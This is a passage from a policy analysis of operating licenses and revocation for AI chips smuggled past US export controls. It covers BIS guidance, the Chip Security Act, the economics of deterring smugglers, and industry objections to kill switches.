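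BIS could solve this by authorizing in advance provisional licenses lasting up to a fixed number of days. Its rules on self-disclosure already let people who report a violation ask for permission to continue handling the goods. If BIS signed the licenses itself, its signature could serve as that permission, but the law creating the scheme should make this explicit.

### Manufacturer support and the repair trade

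Manufacturers already withhold support for diverted chips. Nvidia calls unlawful diversion a "losing proposition" in a statement quoted in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026), and has said that it does not service or support diverted systems. An owner of smuggled servers therefore can't return a broken chip under warranty or ask Nvidia's engineers why a cluster keeps failing.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies were repairing banned Nvidia chips in China, and that one of them fixed up to 500 a month. This scale suggests that refusing support makes smuggled chips more expensive to run but not useless.

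Refusing an operating license would be much more effective than refusing support, as long as the chip's security held, because a repair shop can replace a fan or a faulty memory chip but can't produce the issuer's signature. Repair shops would be an obvious place to find people who could defeat that security, since they already have the tools, the skill and broken chips to practice on.

Legitimate owners use independent repairers too. If a repair changes a part that stores the device ID or the license record, the chip may look as though someone has tampered with it. The issuer would need a way to register such repairs, or owners would depend entirely on the manufacturer for repairs.

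### The May 2026 guidance

BIS doesn't always want chips to stop working when their sale broke the rules. Since November 2023, an export license requirement had applied to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. In January 2025, BIS moved part of this requirement into the broader AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. Some companies then asked whether the older requirement still applied.

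On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) answered that it did. But the guidance also said that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise followed the EAR didn't have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips because of it.

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* treats this as apparent relief from General Prohibition Ten for operators that had obtained chips contrary to the guidance. The law firm points out that BIS doesn't define "bona fide operator." The term seems likely to cover a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that bought chips openly, believing that BIS had suspended the requirement, but not a front company that used forged papers.

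FDD, a Washington think tank that favors stricter controls on China, criticized the decision. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that the department should start revoking Chinese firms' access to American chips they obtained unlawfully, but it doesn't explain how. BIS could order the operator of a foreign data center to stop running such chips, but it would need the operator or a local government to comply. Operating licenses would give BIS a direct way to revoke access.

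The guidance also shows why an issuer shouldn't automatically refuse a chip because of a violation. If an issuer had refused every chip sold without the required export license, it would have shut down data centers that BIS had decided to leave running. The issuer's rules need an entry for chips that were sold unlawfully but whose use BIS currently tolerates. If BIS later stopped tolerating their use, the issuer could switch the chips to provisional licenses and give customers a deadline to move.

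### The November 2026 rule

BIS's new export license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Morrison Foerster adds that qualifying shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period, and that the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

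An American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without an export license, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. The issuer could get the permitted user and site from the Malaysian company's export license, but would have to rely on the exporter's report for the American company.

The rule's treatment of existing data centers has the same gap as the older tools. Operators that keep renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies without obtaining an export license by the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions." An operator planning to expand would take that seriously, but one that already has all the chips it needs might keep renting without a license.

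Refusing operating licenses would also affect that second operator. It would be much harsher, though, because the same chips may serve customers who aren't Chinese. The issuer could first offer provisional licenses that require the operator to reduce its rentals to Chinese companies below the threshold.

### When to refuse and when to wait

Suspects who are refused a license can infer that someone has noticed the diversion. They may delete messages, move money or warn their suppliers, so investigators may want the issuer to keep signing licenses while they obtain search warrants. In the Houston case, Yuan allegedly directed discussions about a story that would persuade federal authorities to release detained equipment. A refused license could prompt similar preparation.

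However, waiting lets the user keep running the chips. Over another two weeks, the 260 chips still missing would supply about 87,000 chip-hours, worth $262,000 in rent. That may be acceptable if the delay helps identify the smugglers, who could otherwise divert thousands more chips, but not if the user is about to finish training a dangerous model.

Refusing the 40 recovered chips gives nothing away, because the raid has already alerted whoever was running them. For the other 260, the issuer could work in this order:

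1. Save the records of every past license request and match the device IDs to serial numbers.
2. Tell BIS and the prosecutors, and ask whether a refusal would interfere with a planned search.
3. If it would, keep signing the shortest possible licenses for up to 14 days.
4. Refuse the chips on the day of the search, or on day 14 if there hasn't been one.

This delays the notice the owner would normally receive with a provisional license, so someone outside the investigation should approve the delay in writing. Investigators shouldn't get a second delay just by asking. An innocent operator loses little during those two weeks because its chips keep running.

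The issuer can make its requests for information less revealing by sending them often. If each week it required a random 1% of owners to confirm their chips' locations, a suspect who received the same request couldn't tell whether it was routine.

A manufacturer that keeps signing licenses for diverted chips to help an investigation would still risk violating General Prohibition Ten, so it should get BIS's written permission first.

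### Renewal requests as evidence

Someone has to apply every week to keep a diverted chip licensed, which can create records useful to investigators. The issuer can log the device ID and arrival time of each request, and can also require the applicant's name and the chip's location. The email account or web login used to apply may lead investigators to a person they hadn't known about. If the buyer in China relies on the original owner to apply, the two have to stay in contact long after the sale.

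A request can also show what the applicant knew. Many smugglers could claim that they sold the servers honestly and didn't know where the buyer would take them. That defense is much weaker if they then tell the issuer for six months that the servers are still in Johor. Lying to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and the EAR separately prohibit false statements to BIS, including those made through another person. If a manufacturer collects the requests, the form should state that the manufacturer passes them to BIS, so that an applicant can't claim to have misled only a private company.

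A weekly request from automated software is weaker evidence, because the program may keep copying the same address from an old settings file for years after the chips have moved, without anyone deciding to lie. The issuer could fix this by requiring a named employee to confirm the location every three months and whenever a chip moves.

### Whether companies would stop reporting violations

BIS relies partly on companies to report their own violations. When a company reports a serious violation itself, BIS's penalty guidelines cap the starting point for the fine at half of the legal maximum. Automatic revocation could cancel out much of that benefit.

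Revocation wouldn't matter to the victim of a theft, as long as the issuer refused licenses only for the stolen chips. It becomes a problem when the company still has the chips and earns money from them. Suppose an operator discovers that its staff moved 300 chips from Malaysia to its own data center in Thailand without the required export license. The chips earn about $7.9 million a year in rent. The maximum fine is $37.5 million, or half that if the operator reports the move.

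Assume for simplicity that BIS always imposes the highest fine available, and that losing the operating licenses costs the operator a year's rent. If it hides the move and BIS finds out, it loses $45.4 million. What it loses by reporting depends on the issuer's policy:

| Policy toward chips in a self-reported violation | Cost of reporting | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
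|---|---|---|
| The issuer refuses renewal automatically | $26.6 million | 59% |
| The issuer keeps the chips running while the operator fixes the problem | $18.75 million | 41% |

An operator that thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught would report under the second policy but not the first. Real companies also care about their reputation, and some will report because the law requires it, so the difference between the percentages matters more than their exact values.

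The issuer should treat a self-reported violation more leniently when the chips are still with a known operator and the issuer can verify where they are. It could sign provisional licenses while the operator applies for an export license or ships the chips back. If the chips are with a prohibited user, the issuer should refuse to license them regardless of who reported the violation, and the company's reward for reporting should be a smaller fine.

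### Whether BIS or the manufacturer should decide

Neither BIS nor the manufacturer can run the revocation process well alone. BIS knows which export licenses it has granted, can see intelligence reports and has the legal authority to decide whether a transfer was allowed. The manufacturer knows which device ID belongs to which serial number, and often who bought the server.

Leaving the decision to the manufacturer would be quick, but the manufacturer would have to choose between offending a customer and risking a violation of General Prohibition Ten. It might keep licensing important customers when the evidence is doubtful, yet refuse small ones at the first sign of trouble. BIS has less reason to favor a large buyer, but it may come under political pressure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether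 officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore into the possible diversion of Nvidia chips.

Petrie's alternative, in which a regulator signs the licenses and the manufacturer passes them on, would work better. The manufacturer should still be able to hold back a renewal for a few days if it learns of a violation before BIS does. BIS would then have to confirm or cancel the hold, and the owner could appeal BIS's decision rather than argue with a private company.

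BIS would need more people to do this. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) points out that the agency's budget is much smaller than the smuggling it polices. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for all its work in fiscal year 2024, well below the value of the servers in the EarthMade case alone.

The signing would need few staff because software could handle almost all of it. Investigating flagged chips would need far more. One round of testing flagged 2,880 chips in the fleet of 100,000. If each took ten hours of staff time, the total would be 28,800 hours, or a year's work for about 16 people. Many flagged chips would share an owner or a cause, which would reduce the total, but a larger fleet or more frequent testing would raise it. If BIS couldn't keep up, owners would wait too long on provisional licenses or lose them without a proper review.

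### The countries where the chips are found

The issuer can refuse an operating license without the cooperation of the country where the chip is located. This is the main practical advantage over seizure. Seizing a chip in Malaysia would require the Malaysian police, and seizing one in China would require the Chinese authorities, who have little reason to help. For chips already in China, refusal may be the only measure that affects them.

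Local authorities still matter because, unlike the issuer, they can enter a warehouse without the operator's permission, question employees and stop the remaining servers from leaving the country. They may also need the issuer's help. If Malaysian police seize a chip whose allowance has run out, they may be unable to test it until the issuer signs a license that lasts a few hours.

A government may resent learning that a foreign agency has shut down computers on its territory, especially if a local hospital was using them. The issuer could give the Malaysian authorities a day's warning, along with the device IDs and a summary of the evidence. It would have to skip the warning if it had specific grounds to fear a leak. The two governments should agree on those exceptions beforehand, because the chips would keep running while they argued about them during an investigation.

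In the November rule, BIS also says it will monitor whether countries tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new export license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system for those that do. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List.

These threats could persuade a government to inspect more data centers, but they could also make it reluctant to admit what it finds, just as automatic revocation could discourage an operator from reporting its own violation. If a country discovers 300 missing chips and hands over their device IDs, it helps the issuer stop them. BIS should count that in the country's favor when deciding whether the country tolerates evasion.

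## Whether revocation would deter diversion and whether the power should exist

Fines and prison sentences threaten the people who sell smuggled chips, provided US courts can reach them. Revocation would mainly hurt the buyer, who might pay full price for a chip that stops working early. If buyers expected this, they would offer less, and smuggling would become less profitable. The size of the discount would depend mostly on how long a diverted chip kept running.

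### How long a diverted chip would run

Suppose a diverted chip would otherwise be useful for four years, and the issuer detects diverted chips at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, which means finding about 39% of the remaining ones each year. A chip counts as detected only once the issuer knows its device ID and refuses its next license. If *λ* is the detection rate and *T* is the chip's useful life, the average time a chip runs before detection is

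(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ = (1 − e^(−2)) / 0.5 ≈ 1.73 years

The buyer therefore gets 43% of the chip's useful life on average. About 14% of the chips run for all four years because the issuer never finds them.

A refused chip also keeps running for some time *d* on the licenses it already holds, which raises the average to

d + (1 − e^(−λ(T − d))) / λ

The table gives the average years of use for a chip that stops immediately, a chip holding one of Petrie's 6.8-day licenses, and a chip holding ten of them.

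| Detection rate per year | Stops immediately | One license (6.8 days) | Ten licenses (68 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.30 (82% of its life) | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| 0.25 | 2.53 (63%) | 2.54 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 (43%) | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.98 (25%) | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 (12%) | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Faster detection reduces use far more than shorter licenses do. For a chip with one license, doubling the detection rate from 0.5 to 1 a year cuts average use by nine months, while shortening the license from 6.8 days to one day cuts it by five days. Stored licenses matter only when detection is already fast. At a detection rate of 2 a year, holding ten of them increases average use by more than a third.

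Assuming a constant rate probably overstates the issuer's effectiveness. Suppose the issuer finds half of the diverted chips after six months, because their sellers were careless, and never finds the other half. The diverted chips are then used for an average of 2.25 years, and the careful smugglers' customers lose nothing.

### What buyers would pay for a chip that might stop

TNW's figure of around $1 million for a B300 server in China, nearly twice the American price, allows a rough estimate of whether smuggling would still be profitable. A buyer who would pay $1 million for four years of use, and who values each year equally, should pay only about $430,000 for an expected 1.73 years. If the server costs $550,000 in the United States, the smuggler would lose about $120,000 on each one, before paying for freight or forged papers. On these assumptions, smuggling stops being profitable once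 the detection rate passes about 0.34 a year.

That result depends heavily on how fast chips lose value and how much buyers will pay. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so revocation takes away the least valuable years of use. If the value of a chip's computing falls by 30% a year, the buyer keeps 53% of the value instead of 43% and might pay $530,000, which would bring the smuggler close to breaking even. Prices could also rise as smuggled chips became scarcer. If a buyer with no other source would pay $1.3 million for a server that was sure to last, selling to that buyer would still be profitable at the original detection rate.

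Some buyers need the chips only briefly. At a detection rate of 0.5 a year, a diverted chip has an 88% chance of going undetected for three months, which may be long enough to train a model. Revocation would deter these buyers much less than it would a company planning to run a cloud service for years.

Buyers would also pay to defeat the licensing hardware. Under the simple assumptions, the expected loss on a $1 million server is about $570,000, or $71,000 for each of its eight chips. Anyone who could reliably unlock chips for less than that would find customers. A buyer with 10,000 chips could justify spending up to about $710 million to break the lock, so a lock that stops only poorly funded attackers would not deter a large buyer for long.

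### How many chips smugglers move

Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He gave no number in that exchange, and others' estimates vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

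CSIS cites a higher figure of more than a million "intentionally downgraded" Nvidia chips arriving through gray markets since October 2022. This figure is a poor guide to diversion because it may include many chips that arrived legally. Nvidia designed its downgraded chips to be legal to sell in China under the rules of the time. CSIS also mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Operating licenses for Nvidia's products would not affect those chips.

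With 140,000 diverted chips, a detection rate of 0.5 a year means identifying about 55,000 device IDs in the first year. At eight chips per server, the 74 missing servers in the Taiwanese case would supply 592 IDs. In the Super Micro case, Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases would amount to about 40,000 chips at $500,000 a server, though not all of them are alleged to have gone to China. An issuer could reach a rate of 0.5 only by uncovering a few very large schemes early, but prosecutors announced the Super Micro case more than a year after the alleged shipments began.

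### Locked phones and stolen harvesters

In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which stops anyone from setting up a stolen iPhone without the owner's password. Over the next year, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half, according to figures that officials in the three cities released in 2015. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, so other factors may have contributed, but the timing suggests that thieves respond when stolen goods lose value.

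The effect didn't last everywhere. London's police now find that most stolen phones go abroad, where many are used again. Thieves also trick owners into giving up their passwords, or sell locked phones for parts. A chip smuggler could similarly send the issuer false license applications, and a disabled AI server still contains ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that someone can sell.

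Phone thefts are usually detected sooner than chip diversions. A theft victim notices within hours and wants the phone locked. In most of the smuggling cases, the person who knows where the chips went is the one who sent them there, so nobody reports the loss and the license issuer has to discover the diversion on its own.

In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. They drove some of it more than 1,000 kilometers to Chechnya, where the combine harvesters wouldn't start because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's account relied on an unnamed local contact, who also said the thieves were looking for people to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

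The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters but didn't prevent the theft, perhaps because they didn't know the lock existed. AI chip smugglers and their customers would know about operating licenses from the start, which makes deterrence more plausible. However, buyers would also have years to prepare a way around the licenses.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The best-known objection is in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by David Reber, the company's chief security officer. Reber argues that a built-in control that can disable a chip without its user's consent is a permanent flaw and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." He says good security uses several layers so that no single failure can bring down a system, and a kill switch deliberately creates such a failure point. He compares buying a chip with a kill switch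 to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Supporters of operating licenses can answer part of this. Buyers would know about the scheme before they paid, and it doesn't need a remote command that a hacker could send to the chip. Nvidia also lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the products that contain its processors, but operating licenses could be limited to chips for AI data centers. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment makes that distinction, though its requirements are much milder.

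The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer because an operating license does give someone other than the owner control over whether the chip works, and disclosure doesn't change that. Reber rejects phone-tracking and remote-wipe features as precedents because they are optional and the user controls them. This is a fair distinction, and it makes John Deere's lock a closer comparison than Apple's.

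Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a US government design from 1993 that encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could defeat the government's access while keeping the encryption. The project failed partly because buyers didn't trust it. For operating licenses, Blaze's result is better evidence of the risk that smugglers would evade the control than of the risk that hackers would seize it.

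Nvidia has since accepted more supervision of its customers, but not disabling their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can check a chip's location and identity. The software already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. A smuggler can decline to run the software, but Nvidia would then have a reason to ask why a chip it had sold was not reporting.

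### What attackers and insiders could do

An attacker who stole the issuer's signing key could forge licenses for chips that the issuer had refused to license, but couldn't use the key to shut down legitimate chips. To do that, the attacker would have to keep the issuing service offline until the chips' stored licenses expired, destroy every copy of the key, or insert false entries in the revocation list.

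An outage could still be expensive. If 100,000 chips that each rent for $3 an hour stopped for a week, their owners would lose about $50 million in rent, plus the cost of interrupted work. Spreading signing keys among several issuers makes forgery harder but can make an outage more likely, because more issuers have to be working.

An insider's easiest method is to add false entries. To limit this, the signing software could require approval from outside the issuer before refusing more than 1% of chips in a week. Even the justified refusal of about 1,815 chips in the earlier fleet of 100,000 would have needed that approval. The limit would not protect a small company from an official with a grudge, who would need to list only a few dozen device IDs. The independent decision and quick appeal matter more for that company.

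Governments could misuse the power openly. After the Melitopol thefts, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that a company able to disable stolen tractors could disable any farmer's tractor, and so could anyone who hacked or coerced the company. An American president could likewise threaten to withhold licenses from an ally's data centers during a trade dispute. Joint issuers could block such a threat, but one of them might also protect diverted chips.

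### Whether manufacturers could build it

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the bill in March because it would require complex on-chip security mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The association, whose members include Nvidia, says it opposes diversion and would discuss other ways to prevent it.

Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a co-sponsor of the bill, gives a different account. He says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could carry out the bill's measures but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. The company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable.

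Neither side of that dispute addressed operating licenses. The bill's most demanding option has a chip report its location when it comes online, which software can largely do. A license, by contrast, must withstand attacks by a buyer who holds the chip and has a lot of money at stake. For revocation, CNAS's estimate that adequate protection would take 18 months to four years to build is therefore more relevant than Nvidia's reported confidence about tracking. For the same reason, the industry's doubts weigh more heavily against revocation than against location checks.

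### The H20 dispute and foreign buyers

Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia of building a remote kill switch into its chips, which the company refuses to do. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese data centers under US export controls. In July 2025, soon after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency demanded documents on an alleged backdoor that could work as a remote kill switch. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed, and Reber's blog post followed.

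Opponents of revocation can point out that the H20 drew suspicion even though no law required tracking and nobody had publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the chip. The Chinese agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, so a bill that had not passed was already affecting sales talks. A real licensing requirement would give foreign buyers a much more definite reason for suspicion.

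But China is a weak test of whether other buyers would leave. Its government wants companies to use Chinese chips and had reasons to question Nvidia's chips regardless of the bill. China is also the country the controls target. The more important buyers are in places such as Malaysia, the Gulf states and Europe, where the United States wants its chips to remain the standard.

Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but warns that a government mandate would suggest growing US control over American AI technology and lead buyers to question its security, reliability and privacy. If tracking alone has that effect, the power to stop a chip from working would have a larger one.

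The deterrence formula can also be used to estimate roughly what this distrust costs a lawful buyer who fears a political cutoff. A buyer who sees a 2% chance of a cutoff each year expects to lose about 4% of a chip's four-year life, or $21,000 on a $550,000 server. At 10% a year, the expected loss is 18%, which could be enough to make a competitor's chip attractive. Even the smaller figure may understate the fear, since a cutoff would probably stop all of a country's chips at once, during a crisis.

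A fair appeal process, joint control and a short list of grounds for refusal would make buyers think a political cutoff is less likely. Buyers may also accept a control that gets them chips sooner. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, worried that the new export rules were slowing honest customers and could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he told Martin that the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. An operating license would have to offer buyers more in return than a location check does.

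### How the Chip Security Act moved away from disablement

The earliest version of the *Chip Security Act* came close to making revocation possible. Senator Cotton introduced it in the Senate on 8 May 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. The bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The Commerce Department would then have had a year to study additional security features, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Disabling a chip, slowing it down or requiring an operating license would all fit that description.

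The study would have covered many of the questions in the kill-switch dispute, including each method's cost, its effect on performance, the new vulnerabilities it might introduce and how easily someone could tamper with it. Commerce would also have had to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale, which is the figure to compare with the $71,000 per chip that a buyer might pay. The department would have had to require any method it found appropriate on exported chips within another two years, without a further vote in Congress.

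House members were already working on a rewrite by 15 July 2025, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). By the time Huizenga offered the June 2026 amendment, the emphasis had shifted to detection:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification, within 180 days | A way to check whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, within one year |
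| Checks that leave the chip unchanged | Not enough for the first requirement | Site audits, or confirmation from a trusted company, can count |
| Study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Yes | Dropped |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness and meet two other conditions |

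Geofencing would make a chip stop working or limit itself outside a permitted area. The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need hardware changes, so it would do little to get licensing circuits like Petrie's embedded design into new chips.

Under the amendment, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, but the amendment does not ban them, and it preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Commerce could therefore argue that existing law still lets it make an operating license a condition of an export license. It would also still have to study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. A company challenging the license condition would reply that Congress plainly meant to avoid disablement. The wording allows both arguments, and the department could avoid the dispute by not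 imposing the condition.

Rehman objects that the newer deadlines are far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. The deadlines are maximums, however, so Commerce could act sooner.

### Why some supporters want detection only

Location checks can use existing hardware, and a mistaken result leads to questions instead of a shutdown. They are also easier to sell abroad. Cotton's bill presents security mechanisms partly as a way to permit larger and faster shipments to more countries, and the House amendment calls for recommendations on loosening export controls for chips that have them. Lawmakers who want American chips in more of the world's data centers can support location checks without wanting the power to turn the chips off.

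Detection can also reduce smuggling without disabling any chips, because the seller can stop supplying the customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang told the Senate hearing that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes," according to Mollman. Huang still believes Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, and American authorities are investigating. If any of the boxes had been empty, refusing further sales would have limited future losses but left the missing chips running.

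At a detection rate of 0.5 a year, revocation would take away an average of 2.3 years of use from each diverted chip. Detection alone would take away none, unless police could reach the chip. Revocation with poor detection is almost as weak, since at a rate of 0.1 a year the buyer would keep 82% of the chip's life on average. It is therefore right to build detection first, which would also show whether the issuer could reach a detection rate high enough to make revocation worth its risks.

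Waiting also carries a risk, because chips sold in the meantime may lack hardware that can enforce a license securely, and they could run for years. Congress could reduce that risk by paying for independent attacks on prototype chips now, before deciding whether to require the feature. The study in Cotton's bill would have been a cheap start, but it was dropped, so lawmakers may later have to decide without knowing what circumvention costs.

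### The defense bill in December 2026

Supporters have tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always approves. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were adding three export control measures aimed at China to the bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

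The final text was unsettled in early December, so Congress could still keep the wording on kill switches, restore the study or leave the act out. On 3 December, when Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures, Political Wire quoted Politico describing them as measures that lawmakers "want included" in the package. Scott's support matters because he chairs the committee that received Cotton's bill in 2025. Huizenga's amendment is a proposal to the House Rules Committee, which decides what reaches a vote, so the final law may be worded differently.

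Foster wants to go further, whatever happens to the defense bill. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. If he does, Congress will have to debate the power to stop a chip directly, including who may refuse a license and on what evidence.
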